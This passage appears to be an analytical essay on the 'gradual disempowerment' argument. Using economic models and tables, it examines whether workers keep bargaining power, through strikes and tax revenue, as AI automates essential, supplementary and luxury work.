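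Most critics of the paper accept what it assumes about work. One critic, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that people will no longer earn wages but calls the economic argument unconvincing, because a small fraction of people will still own the capital and receive its income. He expects extreme concentration of power among people and guesses that, if AI systems do what their owners want, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely. A reader of Kulveit and colleagues' forum post announcing the paper made a similar point. Neither reply relies on people still having essential work.

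In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, the economist Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) defends the value of work against a related essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which argues that labour-replacing AI reduces society's incentives to care about people. He points out that labour's share of income has been roughly constant through more than 200 years of automation. This is good evidence against predictions of a steady decline. It is weaker evidence about the last stage of automation, because in Korinek and Suh's example labour's share also barely moves until machines can do about four-fifths of all tasks.

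### A share of income and the power to stop work

The gradual disempowerment argument could assume that labour's share of income falls, that it falls close to zero, or that human work stops being essential. Kulveit and colleagues mention the falling share most, but their summary says that institutions have served people only because of "the necessity of human participation". The relevant measure for that claim is how much others would lose if people stopped working.

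This loss can be very different from labour's share. Suppose that all human work stops at once, and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine work, is above 1. The output rule behind the formula for free tasks then gives the fraction of output that disappears as

1 − (1 − s)^(σ / (σ − 1))

where s is labour's share of income. Labour's share equals the human term's part of the sum in that rule, so removing the term leaves 1 − s of the sum, and the exponent turns this back into output. If σ is below 1, human work is essential and all output disappears.

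| Labour's share | σ below 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 84% | 68% | 60% |
| 10% | 100% | 19% | 12% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 1.2% | 1% |

Workers who receive 1 percent of income can still stop the whole economy if nothing replaces them. The 100 percent figures are too high, because managers would improvise and firms would use up their inventories for a while. But a falling labour share doesn't prove that workers' leverage is falling. According to Autor and Kausik's figures, America's labour share was lower in 2019 than in 1987, but a general strike in 2019 would still have been a catastrophe.

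The possible premises come apart when one applies them to different kinds of remaining work:

| Work left to people | Is labour's share near zero? | Is the share falling? | Has human work stopped being essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some essential tasks | No, in the long run | Possibly, for a time | No |
| Nothing that machines can't do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplementary work only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
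| Luxuries that buyers want a person to make | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |

The gradual disempowerment argument depends on the premise in the last column. A labour share near zero is a sign that the premise holds, but the premise can also hold when the labour share is higher, because people who make luxuries can be well paid without being essential.

### If some essential tasks stay human

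The gradual disempowerment argument fails, at least for influence that comes from work, if some tasks always need people. In Jones and Tonetti's scenario where 3 percent of tasks always do, workers receive all of the income in the long run, and a general strike would stop the whole economy.

General strikes are rare, however, and automation can weaken a partial strike. Korinek and Suh's example has ten units of capital per worker and a σ of 0.2. If machines can do 95 percent of tasks, just over half of the workers are enough to do the other 5 percent, and the rest do the same work as machines. If some workers walk out, others can move to the tasks that only people can do.

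| Workers on strike | Output lost when machines can do half of all tasks | Output lost when machines can do 95% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 90% | 62% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, workers are still indispensable as a group, but a strike by half of them would cut output by only about a twentieth. Employers could probably keep the other half at work with a bonus. Wages have collapsed, and labour's share is 9 percent. So workers' leverage can erode gradually while some tasks remain essential, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Their leverage would recover if capital per worker grew enough, because every worker would then be busy with tasks that machines can't do.

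Essential work may also give influence over some institutions but not others. Suppose that nurses and electricians are irreplaceable while AI runs the police, the tax office and the army. A strike could still force a government to negotiate over pay or working conditions. But nobody inside the government could refuse an order to break the strike, and a machine police force might predict and suppress protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues put a lot of weight on the discretion of officials and soldiers, which cost disease does not protect. Whether a building's guards are people can matter a great deal, even if guarding is a small and easily automated part of the economy.

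### If machines can do everything essential

The argument is strongest where machines can do every task. The loss from a general strike then equals labour's share (see the last column of the labour-share table), which shrinks toward zero in Restrepo's model. Cost disease can't prevent this, because any work that became expensive enough would go to machines.

The result is nearly the same if people keep only supplementary work, which the economy can grow without, such as hospitality or judging court cases. If hotel staff stopped work, guests would miss them or put up with machines, and the rest of the economy would keep producing. Workers could not demand much more than the cost of the compute that would replace them.

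Judges are an exception that the economic models can't capture, because a judge's salary is a tiny part of the economy but her ruling can block a government's actions. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society could reserve for people even when machines can do them. They find that enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages growing. For human influence, which jobs are reserved matters more than how many, so a hundred human judges with real authority might protect people better than a million human waiters.

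A commenter on Kulveit's later post expects taboos against AI in positions of great authority to keep some careers human permanently. Such a taboo would preserve human influence only if the people in those positions actually made the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who keep their titles but rely on AI to advise them, write the laws and explain what the laws mean. Laws that reserve jobs for humans also depend on the state's goodwill, which their argument puts in doubt.

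### If people buy human-made luxuries

Trammell's formula for a consumer who likes human work only mildly lets us compare pay with leverage. In his example, she has one unit of human work while machine-made goods become more and more plentiful. The last column shows how much of her satisfaction she would lose if all human work stopped.

| Machine-made goods per person | Labour's share of spending | Satisfaction lost in a general strike |
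|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 7% |
| 5 | 52% | 6% |
| 10 | 99% | 6% |

Labour's share rises elevenfold, while the harm workers could do by striking falls by a third. The consumer spends nearly all her money on human work because one more machine-made good is worth almost nothing to her, so she gives up very little when she pays for a concert.

The exact percentages depend on the satisfaction formula, which is only an illustration. Measured in goods, the musicians' bargaining power even grows. With ten units of machine-made goods, she would give up about seven to end the strike, compared with about a sixth of her single unit in the first row. The musicians could therefore become rich, but they could not make her accept anything she minded more than a life without concerts, such as a law she hates.

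Trammell, in a piece published by Forethought, doubts that human-made luxuries will keep labour's share high. Even if he is wrong, such goods would protect workers' incomes much better than their leverage, because buyers would still have food, electricity and police protection if the people who make the luxuries went on strike.

Carers for people with dementia could earn the same salary whether no machine can do their job, or a machine can do it nearly as well and families simply prefer a person. A strike would be a disaster in the first case, but in the second, families would lose only the advantage of human care over machine care.

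### Governments that live on taxes from work

Citizens also matter to governments as taxpayers, so a high labour share could give people influence even when their work is not essential. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, calculated what automation would do to public budgets in the European Union, where most countries tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for health care and education out of taxes. They started from simple accounting, with every item as a share of national income:

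deficit = spending on public services − tax on labour income − tax on capital income − tax on private consumption − everything else

Automation moves income from labour to capital, so the same tax rates bring in a smaller share of national income. If the tax rate is 40 percent on labour and 20 percent on capital, each five-point fall in labour's share costs the government one percent of national income.

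In the main scenario, capital takes over another 5 percent of tasks in private business and 2.5 percent in public services, and each newly automated task costs 20 percent less at first. The economy grows by 12 percent. If public services expand as much as people want, the deficit still rises by nearly one percent of national income. Tax receipts grow, but more slowly than the economy. If governments hold public services at their old level, the deficit falls by 1.5 percent of national income.

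Cost disease in public services, the kind of spending Baumol worried about, adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the deficit in this scenario. The effect is small because automation and the gap between the sectors are both modest. The main version of the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 1, so every newly automated task adds its full weight to capital's share. With σ below 1, rising wages would increase the share of spending that goes to the remaining human tasks, and the tax base would shrink less.

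Bastani and colleagues don't discuss political influence, but their accounting helps to test the comparison with oil states. Take the same illustrative tax rates, ignore taxes on consumption, and suppose that the government raises its tax on capital to keep revenue at 32 percent of national income:

| Labour's share of income | Revenue at the old rates | Capital tax rate that restores revenue | Workers' part of revenue afterwards |
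|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 20% | 75% |
| 55% | 31% | 22% | 69% |
| 30% | 26% | 29% | 38% |
| 10% | 22% | 31% | 13% |

In the early stage, a government has strong reason to worry about workers' pay, since workers supply most of its money. By the last row, it can finance itself with a moderate tax on capital, so it hardly needs workers and depends instead on whoever owns the machines.

That escape is open only to governments that can tax the capital. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreigners own the additional capital, government budgets worsen even when public services stay fixed, because income paid abroad avoids consumption taxes and may also avoid capital taxes. A country that rents its AI from American or Chinese companies might come to rely more on taxing its own citizens. Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with oil states best fits the few countries where the AI companies and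 data centres are.

Paying taxes also can't give luxury makers much power over a state that has its own machines. Musicians might pay most of the income tax in Trammell's example, but the government needs revenue to get things like vehicles, buildings and weapons. If the musicians went on strike, the government could take a share of what the machines produce.

Kulveit and colleagues note that when the state hands out AI-generated wealth, people come to depend on the state as it stops depending on them. A universal income would replace lost wages but not the bargaining power that came with them. Existing institutions may still survive, as they did in Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil.

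### Does slow automation leave time to adapt?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual danger is easier to handle than a sudden one, because people will understand it better once it begins, nearly everyone will have a reason to stop it, and AI itself could help. It concludes that work on the problem can wait. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls while some essential tasks still need people, the dangerous stage never arrives.

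In Jones and Tonetti's forecasts at the historical pace of automation, income changes little for decades, which seems to support the critic. But the three futures they forecast look alike for 75 years, even the one in which machines eventually do everything, so people would have time to act but could not tell which future they were in.

The labour share is a poor early warning for the same reason. In Korinek and Suh's example, firms automate one percent of all tasks each year, and once machines can do 82 percent of tasks, labour's share of income falls from 84 percent to 14 percent in eight years. A parliament that waited for a clear decline would have less than a decade to redesign its tax system and pensions, although growth in capital per worker could give it longer. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes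 and how much money it spends without supervision. A count of the essential tasks that still need people would be more useful than any of these, but harder to produce.

Noticing a change doesn't guarantee an effective response. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, recalled the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kulveit and colleagues add that rules limiting AI cost money, so companies will try to get around them and countries that adopt them may fall behind others. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps.

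The comparison with the aristocracy only partly reassures either pessimists or optimists. The aristocrats lost their dominance over more than a century, but other people took their place, and those people needed workers. Workers today are also in a stronger position than the aristocrats were, because for now nothing can replace them.

Cost disease could strengthen workers' bargaining position before they lose it. While essential tasks still need people, workers who become scarcer and better paid can bargain for things that would outlast their jobs, such as shares in compute or legal limits on automated policing. Any such bargain is weak because it depends on others keeping it after the workers can no longer strike. Kulveit's point about property applies here too, since a share in a data centre is worth something only while a state will enforce it.
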